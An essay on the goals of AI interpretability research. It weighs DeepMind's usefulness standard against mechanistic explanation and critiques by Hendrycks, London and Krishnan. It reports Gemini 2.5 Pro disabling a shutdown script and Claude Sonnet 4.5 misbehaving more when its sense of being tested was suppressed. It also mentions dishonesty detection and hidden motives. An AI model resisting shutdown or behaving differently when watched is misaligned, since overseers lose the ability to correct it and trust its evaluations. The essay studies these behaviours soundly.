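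Engineers and safety auditors also have to make decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different standard for them in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier worked out how a network adds numbers on a circle, but the team no longer made complete explanations of that kind its main goal. It decided to start from a practical problem, choose a measurable task that resembles it, and judge methods by how well they do on that task compared with simpler alternatives.

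One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of features. In March 2025 the team had reported trying to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations was almost perfect, even for kinds of request it had not seen in training. Classifiers restricted to about 20 autoencoder features, which were easier to put into words than the raw activations, did well on familiar kinds of request but noticeably worse on new ones.

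An investigator can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. In another 2025 investigation, members of the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished its tasks. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation, but the model's chains of thought suggested that it was unclear which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. The chains of thought alone would have been weak evidence, but changing the prompt tested the explanation they suggested.

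The usefulness standard keeps researchers from being impressed by explanations that merely look good. It also lets them compare different forms of explanation, since a sentence, a diagram and a classifier can all be tested on the same task. Its weakness is that a false account can be useful. Maxwell's model of spinning cells led him to the speed of light, and the descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoders helped investigators find a hidden motive even though many details in them were wrong. An engineer who only wants to block harmful requests may not mind, but one who wants to know whether the filter will still work after the next round of training has more reason to care why it works.

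Researchers can score a method only if they already know the right answer, as in the game where oracles look for a secret word that someone has trained a model to hide. A method that does well on such a task may do badly on a problem that nobody planned. DeepMind's team accepts that these tasks are only stand-ins and recommends choosing ones close to the real problem.

Leo Gao, whose group at OpenAI found the bracket-counting circuit, replied in the same month that full understanding is still worth pursuing. He argued that people who understand a mechanism can diagnose the cause of a fault instead of treating its symptoms. The bracket-counting circuit supports his argument, since his group used it to predict a failure before anyone had observed it. But that circuit came from a small model trained to be easy to read, and DeepMind's team has to deal with models that are already in use.

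### Whether complete explanations are the wrong goal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of work on the mechanisms inside models had, predictably, produced little of practical value. A model needs its billions of parameters, they reasoned, because the patterns it has learned are complicated. If someone could reduce it to an account short enough for a person to understand, a much smaller program should have been able to do the same job.

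One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model with 70 billion parameters. Tom Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads that select the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Their account of these heads held up for the letters A to D, but explained only part of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced the letters with other labels.

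Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns spread across the whole network instead, as scientists study many complex systems at a higher level than their smallest parts. In an approach called representation engineering, researchers compare, for example, a model's activations when it is honest with those when it is dishonest. They use the difference to detect dishonesty or make it less likely, without tracing each step that leads to it.

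Their argument from complexity is strong against attempts to explain a whole language model in a few pages, but weaker against partial explanations. A city map leaves out nearly everything in the city but still shows a driver which bridge is closed. Similarly, an auditor may need to know only whether one input affects one kind of answer, and that relationship can be simple even if the rest of the model is not.

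Hendrycks and Hiscott propose looking for explanations at a higher level than circuits, but the patterns found there have to pass the same tests. A direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in one set of examples may instead track the topic or the tone, and researchers can find out only by changing the direction and trying new cases.

### Whether testing can replace explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a medical AI is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors already accept treatments on evidence that they help patients, even when no one knows how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers discovered how it works, and the way lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London added that theories about causes in medicine are often incomplete or wrong,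 so insisting on an explanation can lead doctors to prefer a worse treatment.

A convincing explanation can be dangerous if it leaves out something that only a trial would reveal. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 heart attack patients who received encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The drugs had seemed likely to save lives because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack.

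The best-known counterexample also comes from medicine. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home would have been dangerous. The researchers feared that a more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network. Rich Caruana, who had worked on it, described the case with several colleagues in a 2015 paper.

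Tests on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this fault, because patients with asthma did well in those records too. London could fairly answer that a trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice would have revealed it, as the heart trial did. But some patients might have died in that trial, and anyone who understood the rule could have seen the problem beforehand. So London's argument is strongest when the tests match how people will use the model and when mistakes during testing do little harm.

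In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argued more broadly that nobody has a clear definition of interpretability, and that people want it mostly as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination. They can often reach those ends more directly. For example, to find out whether a lender treats two groups differently, an auditor can compare its decisions for similar applicants and examine its training data, without knowing what any particular node in the model does.

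This works well for measuring unequal results, but the law determines whether those results are enough to act on. Until 2026, the American credit regulation recognised claims based on a policy's unequal effects, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed this from 21 July. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a lender who uses a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if the criterion is a proxy for something like race or sex and the lender uses it intending to favour or disadvantage people.

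A comparison of approval rates can no longer settle such a case. The regulator would need evidence of which criteria act as proxies and why the lender chose them. An explanation of the model might provide the first, but evidence of the lender's reasons is more likely to be in its emails than in its network. An applicant who wants to know whether the lender got her own payment history wrong also can't find out from a good overall record. Krishnan could reply that a copy of the applicant's data would be enough for that, and in many cases she would be right.

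For safety auditors, the main limit of testing is the number of tests required. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure, and the tests must resemble the situations where people will use the model. To be as confident that it fails less than once in a billion uses, the auditor needs about three billion.

The comparison with drugs also fails here because aspirin acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, whereas a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed activation patterns associated with being tested, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The researchers did not have a complete account of how the model worked, but they had learned that its good results depended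 partly on signs that it was being tested, which they could not have learned from the original results alone.
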